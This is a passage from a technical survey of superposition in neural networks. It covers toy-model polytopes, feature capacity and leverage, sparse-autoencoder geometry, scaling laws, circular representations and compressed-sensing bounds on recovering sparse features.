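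Several of the shapes also solve the *Thomson problem*, the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy. The connection comes from the part of the loss due to single-feature inputs. If every stored feature has length 1, all importances are equal and there is no bias, this part is a constant plus a multiple of $\sum_{i \ne j} \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. This sum is an energy for points on a sphere, but unlike electrons, two points stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart.

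The match with the Thomson problem fails for five points on an ordinary sphere. The solution is a triangular bipyramid, a triangle around the equator plus the two poles. Its average dimensionality is 3/5, but the plot had no cluster at that value. The features had dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, because the bipyramid combines a triangle and an antipodal pair in orthogonal subspaces. Mathematicians call such a combination a *tegum product*. Its factors are *uniform polytopes*, shapes whose corners are all alike, and features in different factors don't interfere.

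Elhage and colleagues thought this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably due in part to the toy model. The clean shapes came from features that were independent, equally important and equally rare. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, its neighbours moved towards it, and past a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the fifth feature was dropped. In two dimensions, gradient descent often missed the best arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

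### Dimensions as a budget

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity a feature's *capacity* and prove that the capacities sum to at most $d$. Training then resembles dividing a limited resource among features. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature, except that features too valuable for this balance get a full dimension and those not valuable enough get none. Features share dimensions only if extra capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase, each feature gets either a full dimension or no capacity.

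Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a different network, one that squares $d$ weighted sums of the features and adds the squares to approximate $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a feature. The first sum penalises features with the wrong strength, and the second penalises interference. A high kurtosis makes interference relatively cheap. Features share dimensions only if their importance lies between $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a cutoff that depends on the width. That range is empty unless $\kappa > 3$, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

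Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are uniformly distributed on an interval centered at zero, then $\kappa = 1.8/p$, so sharing is possible when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$, features whose importances differ by a factor of up to 17.5 can share. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this network, but the ReLU model has much the same trade-off.

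The squaring network's solutions form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU network forms many small polytopes. The squaring network's loss depends only on the features' lengths and capacities, so when features are equally important, all equal-length tight frames are equally good and a pentagon has no advantage. Squaring also treats positive and negative overlaps alike, while a ReLU removes only the negative ones. This is good evidence that the polytopes come from the ReLU rather than from superposition in general.

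### What a fully spent budget implies

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, ask what must be true when the capacities add up to exactly $d$. Their example puts five game concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

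This is the triangular bipyramid again. Permuting the columns of $W$ reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix but leaves $F$ unchanged. $F$ has two eigenspaces, one spanned by the three hand-game features, with eigenvalue $3/2$, and one spanned by the two coin features, with eigenvalue $2$. Each feature lies in one eigenspace, and its capacity is its squared length divided by that eigenvalue. This gives $2/3$ for each hand-game feature and $1/2$ for each coin feature. The total is $3 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 3$, which is all the capacity available in three dimensions.

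Ivanov and colleagues prove that this always happens when the budget is fully spent. Capacity can be written as $D_i = \|w_i\|^4 / (w_i^\top F w_i)$. Assume $F$ is invertible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\|w_i\|^4 \le (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i)$, so

$$D_i \le w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i .$$

The right-hand sides sum to the trace of $F^{-1}F$, which is $d$. This proves the capacity bound. If the capacities sum to $d$, every inequality must be an equality, which requires $F w_i = \lambda w_i$ for some $\lambda$. So each feature is an eigenvector of $F$. Features with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame in their own subspace.

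The theorem does not always determine the shape that a group of features forms. For example, two triangles in orthogonal planes have the same eigenvalue, so $F$ has a single four-dimensional eigenspace and doesn't separate them. A group of unit vectors is certain to be a simplex only if it has exactly one more feature than dimensions. Otherwise many different tight frames fit, and distinguishing them requires more information from the Gram matrix.

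In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, Ivanov and colleagues found that the capacities summed to approximately $d$. The evidence comes mainly from the wider networks, because the capacities of random unit vectors would sum to about 99% of $d$ at width 16 but only about two thirds of $d$ at width 512. At high sparsity some features spread over several eigenspaces. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a clearer exception. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each inactive 99% of the time, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08 and overlapped slightly with many others. Those capacities sum to only about 13 out of 20, so the theorem doesn't apply. The features were stored, since their mean squared length was 1.40, but a dimensionality cutoff of 0.1 would have classed them all as dropped.

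### How much superposition can gain, and what happens at scale

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much superposition can lower the loss in a version of the toy model that has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power $t^m$, such as the cube. The bounds are on the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active and $d$ is the width of the hidden layer. With orthogonal features, or in a linear network, the reduction is at most of order $pd$. With superposition, given enough features and $p$ no larger than $d^{-m}$, the best reduction is of order $pd^m$, as though the layer had $d^m$ dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a cubing network of width 10 could handle 1,000 features instead of 10.

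The proof uses $d^m$ directions whose overlaps are all of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Raising an overlap to the power $m$ and squaring it for the loss gives a term of order $d^{-m}$, so $d^m$ of these terms add up to a constant, comparable to the signal from one feature. But the upper and lower bounds match only when, on average, at most one of the features is active. The directions come from an intricate construction with finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds anything like it.

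In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the original ReLU model at a much larger size, with 10,000 equally important features and about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one stored at nearly equal lengths and one dropped almost entirely, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width $d$ grew, the stored group expanded until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows like $k \ln(n/k)$, an expression that also appears in compressed sensing, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the average number active. The loss falls slowly below that width and is roughly proportional to $1/d$ well above it.

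Guo and colleagues treat interference as Gaussian noise, with the smallest average squared overlap that the total-overlap bound allows. Their theory involves no polytopes, and it predicts both the number of stored features and the loss well, though it slightly overestimates the loss once all features are stored. At this size, the exact shape seems to matter little for the loss. Pentagons and antiprisms occur when only a few features interact.

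### Correlated features

Features in text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues had already tested features that always activate together, and found that the network makes them orthogonal if it can, places them side by side if it can't, and merges them into one direction when dimensions are very scarce. Features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other.

Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can be useful. Suppose the feature values, after subtracting their means, all lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. In the best linear network, $W^\top W$ is then the projection onto that subspace. Feature $i$'s own direction contributes $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ to its reconstructed value, and interference from the other features contributes the remaining $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$. With twelve features arranged symmetrically around a circle ($d = 2$), each direction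 has a squared length of $1/6$, so the other features contribute five sixths of each reconstructed value.

They trained ReLU networks on twelve features with cyclic correlations like these. At widths below 6 the feature directions formed a circle, between 6 and 10 they formed antipodal pairs, and at 12 they were orthogonal. The circle solution is also a tight frame, because $WW^\top$ is the identity whenever $W^\top W$ is a projection of rank $d$, and it uses all the available capacity. We therefore can't tell from full capacity use whether a network is filtering out interference or making use of it.

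The same thing happened when Prieto and colleagues trained the model to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" near "December". A purely linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two of them were orthogonal. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with its context than when it was the only active feature. At width 800, though, only 522 words passed a test for linear recovery at an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 needed the nonlinearity.

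Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the linear arrangement. The weights of a projection have a total squared length of only $d$, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU needs a squared length of roughly 1 for every stored feature. Related words formed clusters at width 200. The clusters faded by width 800 but returned with weight decay. Since real language models train with weight decay, clusters and circles may be a better guide to them than isolated polytopes. But a circle doesn't prove that the features are correlated. Networks trained on modular addition arrange uncorrelated numbers in circles because they compute with sines and cosines.

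### Shared neurons with width to spare

All of these arrangements come from a shortage of dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues instead studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron (summarised by Shi and colleagues). Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and a sparsity penalty or noise during training can then make this overlap permanent. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes their mathematical result as showing that a constant fraction of such collisions can leave neurons polysemantic.

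If each of 1,000 features were assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron. Making the layer wider reduces these collisions but doesn't rule them out.

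## Feature overlap measured in trained models

In a toy model, the feature directions are the columns of $W$, but no such list is known for a trained language model. Researchers therefore measure the geometry of substitutes, usually the directions an SAE has learned or the vectors a model assigns to its output tokens.

### Leverage and the interference floor

The total-overlap bound puts a floor under the interference that linear probes pick up. How close a particular set of directions can get to it depends on the best probe for each feature. A probe $b$ for feature $i$ must satisfy $b \cdot w_i = 1$, and its total squared interference is $b^\top F b - 1$, where $F = WW^\top$ is the frame operator. The smallest possible value is $1/\ell_i - 1$, where

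$$\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$$

is the feature's *leverage*. Leverage is 1 if the other features leave a whole dimension to feature $i$, and it falls as they crowd into the same part of the space. The same expression appeared earlier as an upper limit on a feature's capacity.

As before, these values sum to $d$. The total interference is $\sum_i 1/\ell_i - n$. When the sum of several positive numbers is fixed, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest if they are all equal. Here that means $\ell_i = d/n$ for every feature, which gives exactly the floor, $n^2/d - n$. With $c = d/n$, the excess over the floor is

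$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\ell_i} - \frac{n^2}{d} = \sum_i \frac{(\ell_i - c)^2}{c^2\,\ell_i}.$$

So the distance from the floor depends only on how uneven the leverages are. Three small sets of directions in a plane illustrate this:

| Directions | Leverages | Interference | Floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ twice, $(0,1)$ once | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
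| $(1,0)$ twice, $(0,1)$ twice | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last set reaches the floor, yet it is useless for telling its features apart, since each one has an exact duplicate.

Borobia and colleagues calculated this ratio for 40 released matrices, of which 24 were SAE decoders and 16 were MLP output weight matrices from a hybrid language model. They scaled every direction to length 1 so that differences in length couldn't affect the result. They also examined SAEs that other researchers had trained on a small language model (SmolLM2-135M) and, with the same recipe, on a copy of it with random weights.

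| Matrices | Interference relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs trained on the model with random weights | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Every released matrix had more overlap than a random matrix of the same shape. Fitting an SAE isn't enough to cause this, because SAEs trained on a model with random weights stayed near the floor, and SAEs on the trained model were further from it in all ten layers. The excess therefore seems to reflect something the model learned. It varied a lot with depth, from 1.2018 at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B to 1.0178 at its last layer, but barely changed with dictionary size.

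A network that had learned nothing would be closer to the floor, so closeness is no sign of learned efficiency.

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks whose loss they could choose. With the usual squared error, interference was 18.6 to 32.3 times the floor, because some feature directions became much shorter than others and had tiny leverages. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it was about 1.0002 times the floor. Untrained networks were also close to the floor, so a better sign of learning is how many features can be active before linear detection of some feature must fail. At width 200, 8 features could typically be active in the networks trained on the fourth power, compared with 6 in untrained ones. This relative advantage was smaller at width 400.

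These results have limits. An SAE may contain latents that never fire but still change the leverage of all the others. Only one model had a random-weight counterpart, and the small networks all learned the same kind of task. Borobia and colleagues also did not test whether a higher ratio makes probing or steering worse in practice.

### Overlap and scaling laws

When features far outnumber dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is close to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width, so doubling the width halves it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this to explain an observed *scaling law*: a language model's prediction loss tends to fall as a power of its size.

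In a toy ReLU model trained on features of unequal frequency, weight decay controlled how many features the network stored. With strong decay, it kept only the most common features, and its loss was proportional to the total frequency of those it dropped. This loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha > 1$, the loss falls roughly as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. When training instead pushed the feature directions towards length 1, the network stored every feature and the loss came from their squared overlaps. The loss then fell roughly as $1/d$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, and faster when $\alpha$ was above about 1.5.

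To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Across four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$. They then fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0$$

and found $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. For the Chinchilla models, whose scaling law is well known, they derived an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

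The fit is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the mechanism. An exponent of exactly 1 falls outside both margins. The match in overlaps is weak evidence about training, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of $1/d$. Tokens in the output matrix are also only a small part of what a model represents. The biggest problem is that larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so a fit against width can't separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss that comes from processing in the transformer layers, but they argue that it should be similar in size to the loss from overlap if developers balance width and depth sensibly. They also acknowledge that they have not solved their toy model mathematically. A stronger test would change the overlap in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed.

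### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features from how an SAE's activity is spread over its latents. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total activation that belongs to latent $i$ over a large sample of inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

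and the measure of superposition is $n_{\text{eff}}/d$. Four equally active latents count as 4. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

On 100 toy models, these estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents fired but the effective number was 5,600. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the SAE got larger, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks analysed with the same SAE settings. Another weakness is that the formula contains no angles, so overlap between the latents' directions has to be inferred from how many latents share the activity.

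Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test an idea that Elhage and colleagues had raised, that superposition makes networks vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes an attacker who changes many features by a small amount each, choosing the signs so that all their interference with one target feature adds up. Random directions at $d = 4096$ have an average absolute overlap of about 0.0125, so shifting 1,000 features by only 0.05 each in this way moves the reading of the target by about 0.6. A negative bias that filters out ordinary interference may not stop this.

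Bereska and colleagues found that training a network on adversarial examples sometimes increased superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, this training should reduce it. The effective number of features as much as doubled on image tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. It tended to fall in narrow networks and rise in wide ones.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness, but weaker evidence against the mechanism itself, because a network could store more features and still arrange them so that harmful overlaps are smaller. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports a role for the arrangement. Networks trained from different random starts arranged uncorrelated input features differently, but strong correlations across all the features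 made the arrangements nearly identical. The similarity of the arrangements governed how well an attack on one network transferred to another.

### Circles and the space between their points

All of these measurements assume one direction per feature. The best-known challenge to that assumption is the circular representations of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues found. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way and breeds of dog in the second. A circle can't be split in either way because each coordinate restricts the other. On a unit circle, for example, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1. Engels and colleagues therefore restated the superposition hypothesis using nearly orthogonal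 low-dimensional subspaces instead of single directions.

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether they do in three language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 barely changed the model's output near each weekday but changed it rapidly in between. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes, which may explain why earlier work found a continuous circle.

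Another experiment tested whether time of day might fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it to the other day.

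Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. But part of the step pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges ages, temperatures and colours along curved surfaces, or *manifolds*, and that moving between points on them changed its outputs smoothly. Continuity is more plausible for those concepts, but a smooth plot isn't enough to establish it.

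### Does superposition explain where features point?

If weekdays are seven separate states, one direction per weekday may be enough to describe them, but that doesn't explain why the directions are in calendar order. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this a general objection. Suppose someone had a perfect list of a model's features and knew when each was active, but placed their directions in some other nearly orthogonal arrangement. This would lose the order of the weekdays and the clusters of related features that researchers see when they map SAE latents in two dimensions, even though the superposition hypothesis implies that nothing important would be missing. Apollo Research considers three ways to account for this structure: explaining each shape separately, adding a theory of feature positions to superposition, or replacing superposition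 with a new theory.

Correlations are a partial answer. They account for the circle of months in the toy model of Prieto and colleagues. Apollo Research had anticipated that someone might add correlations to the description, but doubted that a huge table of them would count as understanding. Correlations also explain only how an arrangement arises, and the model may not use it. The evidence on use is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, while Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which Llama does such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish *incidental* interference, which only saves space, from *structural* interference, which reflects a relationship between concepts. An overlap matrix alone doesn't show which kind a given overlap is.

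### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

An SAE can represent a circle even though each of its latents is a single direction. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes of the plane reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. With 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart, every point is within 7.5 degrees of a latent, so one active latent leaves a squared error of at most $\sin^2(7.5°)$, or 1.7%. If the training loss penalizes the number of active latents, the second solution can have the lower total loss.

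*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on a toy circle and found this kind of *tiling*, with each latent covering an arc. The extra latents reduced the loss only slightly. In a real SAE, tiling might leave too few latents for rarer features. It might also contribute to the uneven leverages in released dictionaries, because 24 latents in a plane that no other latent overlaps have a total leverage of only 2.

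Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs preserved the curved shapes in the activations but spread each one over far more latents than its dimension required, and many of these latents were partly redundant. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they fired once per decade, while others responded to the decade. Someone inspecting a single latent would see only part of the curve, and steering with that latent could push the activation off the curve.

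To reassemble the fragments, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tended to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each one fires. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the angle between their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly in the comparison because latents on different parts of a curve needn't point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround until there are tools that search for curved shapes directly, as bilinear autoencoders are designed to do.

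## Compressed sensing and the reading back of sparse features

Someone who knew the correct feature directions for a layer, the columns of $W$, would still have to recover the feature values $f$ from the activation vector $h = Wf$ to interpret an input. This is a system of $d$ equations in $n$ unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions when $n > d$. *Compressed sensing* is the mathematical study of when sparsity singles out one of them. Its results assume that $f$ is *$k$-sparse*, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero, and specify how large $d$ must be and which decoders can find $f$.

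### When only one sparse answer fits

Two lists of feature values, $f$ and $f'$, give the same activation vector when $W(f - f') = 0$. If both are $k$-sparse, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so a collision requires $2k$ or fewer columns of $W$ to be linearly dependent. The *spark* of a matrix, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines it, is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. So whenever

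$$k < \tfrac12\,\text{spark}(W),$$

no two $k$-sparse lists collide. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$, and Gaussian random directions reach that value with probability 1. At $d = 4096$, random directions therefore give every set of up to 2,048 active features its own activation vectors.

The triangle of three unit vectors at 120 degrees has a much smaller margin. Any two of its vectors are independent, but all three sum to zero, so its spark is 3 and the theorem covers only $k = 1$. With two active features, $(1, 1, 0)$ produces the same activation vector as $(0, 0, -1)$ if feature values can be negative. With all three active at equal strength, the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. Shi and colleagues add that the error has no upper limit, because the activation stays at zero however strong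 the three features become.

Computing the spark of a large matrix means searching through subsets of its columns, which is rarely feasible. The coherence $\mu$ gives a cheap substitute. Take any $p$ unit columns. Their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to at most $(p-1)\mu$ in absolute value. If that is below 1, the matrix is invertible and the columns are independent. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and sparse answers are unique when

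$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

This guarantee is reliable but covers few active features. By the Welch bound, the coherence $\mu$ is at least about $1/\sqrt d$ when features far outnumber dimensions, so the guarantee can never cover many more than $\sqrt d/2$ active features. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence is about 0.1 and the guarantee covers up to five active features.

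In a trained network $h$ only approximately equals $Wf$, so recovery of $f$ must also be stable under small errors. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, show that if $h$ is within distance $\eta$ of $Wf$, the sparsest list that reproduces $h$ to within $\eta$ differs from $f$ by at most $2\eta/\sqrt{1 - \mu(2k-1)}$. With five active features and a coherence of 0.1, that is about six times $\eta$.

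### Finding the sparse answer

Even when the sparsest solution is unique, it can be hard to find. With a million features and 20 of them active, there are about $4 \times 10^{101}$ possible active sets, and finding the sparsest solution of a general linear system is NP-hard. Two shortcuts work well in practice.

*Orthogonal matching pursuit* is greedy. It picks the direction that overlaps most with $h$, fits $h$ as well as possible with the directions picked so far, subtracts the fit from $h$, and repeats the search on what remains. *Basis pursuit* uses linear programming to efficiently find the list with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |f_i|$ among all lists with $Wf = h$. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that both methods find the correct list whenever $k$ satisfies the coherence condition above.

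Any solution competing with $f$ has the form $f + v$, where $v$ is nonzero and $Wv = 0$. If $S$ is the set of active features, adding $v$ lowers the sum of absolute values by at most $\sum_{i \in S} |v_i|$ and raises it by $\sum_{i \notin S} |v_i|$. Basis pursuit tends to find sparse answers because the reduction can come only from the entries in $S$, which are few when $f$ is sparse. It succeeds on every $k$-sparse list exactly when each such $v$ has less weight on any $k$ entries than on all the others, a condition called the *null space property*. In the triangle, $v$ is always a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$, so any one entry has less weight than the other two, and basis pursuit works for $k = 1$. It fails for $k = 2$, where it turns $(1, 1, 0)$ into $(0, 0, -1)$, which has a smaller sum.

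Bruckstein and colleagues tested both methods on 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The spark was 101, so any solution with up to 50 active features was unique. The coherence was 0.424, which guarantees success only for a single active feature. In 100 trials at each sparsity level, both methods recovered the correct set of features when up to 26 were active. The guarantee is much weaker than this result because coherence depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most, and a typical active set contains few pairs with such a large overlap.

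### Restricted isometry and the width $k \log(n/k)$

A better guarantee has to consider groups of directions together. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced the one that became standard. $W$ has the *restricted isometry property* of order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1 - \delta_s)\,\|f\|^2 \le \|Wf\|^2 \le (1 + \delta_s)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every $s$-sparse $f$. The matrix may crush most vectors, but it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse ones. If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, two different $k$-sparse lists can't collide, because their difference is $2k$-sparse and keeps a nonzero length. A stricter condition makes basis pursuit work as well. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves exact recovery for $\delta_{2k} < 1/3$ by showing that this implies the null space property.

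Random directions have the property at a surprisingly small width, and a union bound shows why. For one fixed $f$, the chance that a random $W$ changes its squared length by more than a fraction $\delta$ is at most about $e^{-c\delta^2 d}$ for some constant $c$. There are at most $(en/2k)^{2k}$ ways to choose $2k$ columns. For each choice, it is enough to check a grid of test vectors, whose number is also exponential in $k$. The total chance of failure is then at most

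$$\left(\frac{Cn}{k}\right)^{2k} e^{-c\delta^2 d}$$

for another constant $C$, which is tiny once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $k \ln(n/k)$. That expression is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible active sets. A layer can thus afford many more features at little cost in width, while the cost of more *active* features is close to proportional.

The constants in such proofs are very pessimistic. For random matrices with half as many rows as columns, the proof by Candes and Tao covers sparsity levels up to 0.023% of $n$, but recovery worked up to about 17% in their experiments. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, simulated sparse features in superposition and found that recovery began to work at a width of about $2k\ln(n/k)$. For a million features with 20 active, that is about 430 dimensions.

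All this applies to a trained network only if its feature directions have the restricted isometry property or something like it. Choosing directions at random is one way to get such a property, and training might be another.

### Two features in one dimension

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, while a neural network layer or a linear probe performs a much simpler computation. The earlier example of two features stored with opposite signs in one dimension shows how much the recovery of features depends on the decoder.

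There $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the ReLU decoder, which returns $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, is wrong only when both features are active. If each feature is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other, and 0 otherwise, the mean squared error on each is therefore $p^2$. The variance of a feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

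This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

For a linear decoder, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

at every $p$. Rarity doesn't help, because a linear decoder makes an error whenever *either* feature is active, and the errors become rare at the same rate as the feature itself.

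(The ReLU decoder here is also basis pursuit in disguise. If feature values can't be negative, the list with the smallest sum that satisfies $f_1 - f_2 = h$ is exactly $(\text{ReLU}(h), \text{ReLU}(-h))$.)

The limit of one half is a special case of a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder explains at most $d/n$ of their variance on average. The map from true to estimated feature values has rank at most $d$, and the squared distance from any such matrix to the $n \times n$ identity is at least $n - d$. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average $R^2$ is at most $1/16$.

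A linear probe can have a terrible $R^2$ and still be an excellent detector of a rare feature. Suppose 20 of the 65,536 features are active at a time, each with a value of 1. Interference on a random direction then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a threshold at one half would almost always give the right answer. The $R^2$ is terrible because it measures this error relative to the feature's own variation, and the feature is nearly always 0, so its standard deviation is only 0.017.

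### Linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring errors on the scale of the feature values. Their exact condition for linear accessibility is that every feature $i$ has a probe $b_i$ with

$$|b_i \cdot Wf - f_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every $k$-sparse $f$ with entries between $-1$ and 1. Write $d(n, k, \varepsilon)$ for the smallest width at which some choice of directions and probes achieves this. Both are free, so a lower bound on this width applies to every possible network.

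The upper bound uses nearly orthogonal directions and reads each feature along its own direction. If the coherence is at most $\varepsilon/k$, the interference from $k$ active features stays within $\varepsilon$. Random directions have such a low coherence at a width of order

$$\frac{k^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed number $k$ of active features, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width. However, the required width grows with $k^2$, rather than with $k$ as in basis pursuit.

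Most of that price is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that

$$d(n, k, \varepsilon) \ge c_\varepsilon\, \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\, \ln\frac nk,$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on $\varepsilon$, provided that $n > 5k^3/\varepsilon^2$. The proof supposes that $d$ is smaller than this and finds an input on which some probe fails:

1. Collect the overlaps $b_i \cdot w_j$ in an $n \times n$ matrix. Its rank is at most $d$, and its diagonal entries are within $\varepsilon$ of 1. Say that two features interfere if either one's probe has an overlap above $\varepsilon/k$, in absolute value, with the other's direction.
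2. Take any group of $r = n/(4k+1)$ features. If no two of them interfered, their block of the matrix would be close to the identity, and Alon's bound would force its rank above $d$. So every group of this size contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines that can leave no group of $r$ points unconnected. In this graph it implies that some probe has at least $2k$ overlaps above $\varepsilon/k$.
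4. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. Turn on exactly those $k$ features, and their interference adds up to more than $\varepsilon$ on a feature that is off.

A single overlap just above $\varepsilon/k$ does little harm, so the proof needs one probe with many such overlaps. Turán's theorem implies that such a probe exists when there are many bad pairs, even if they are scattered.

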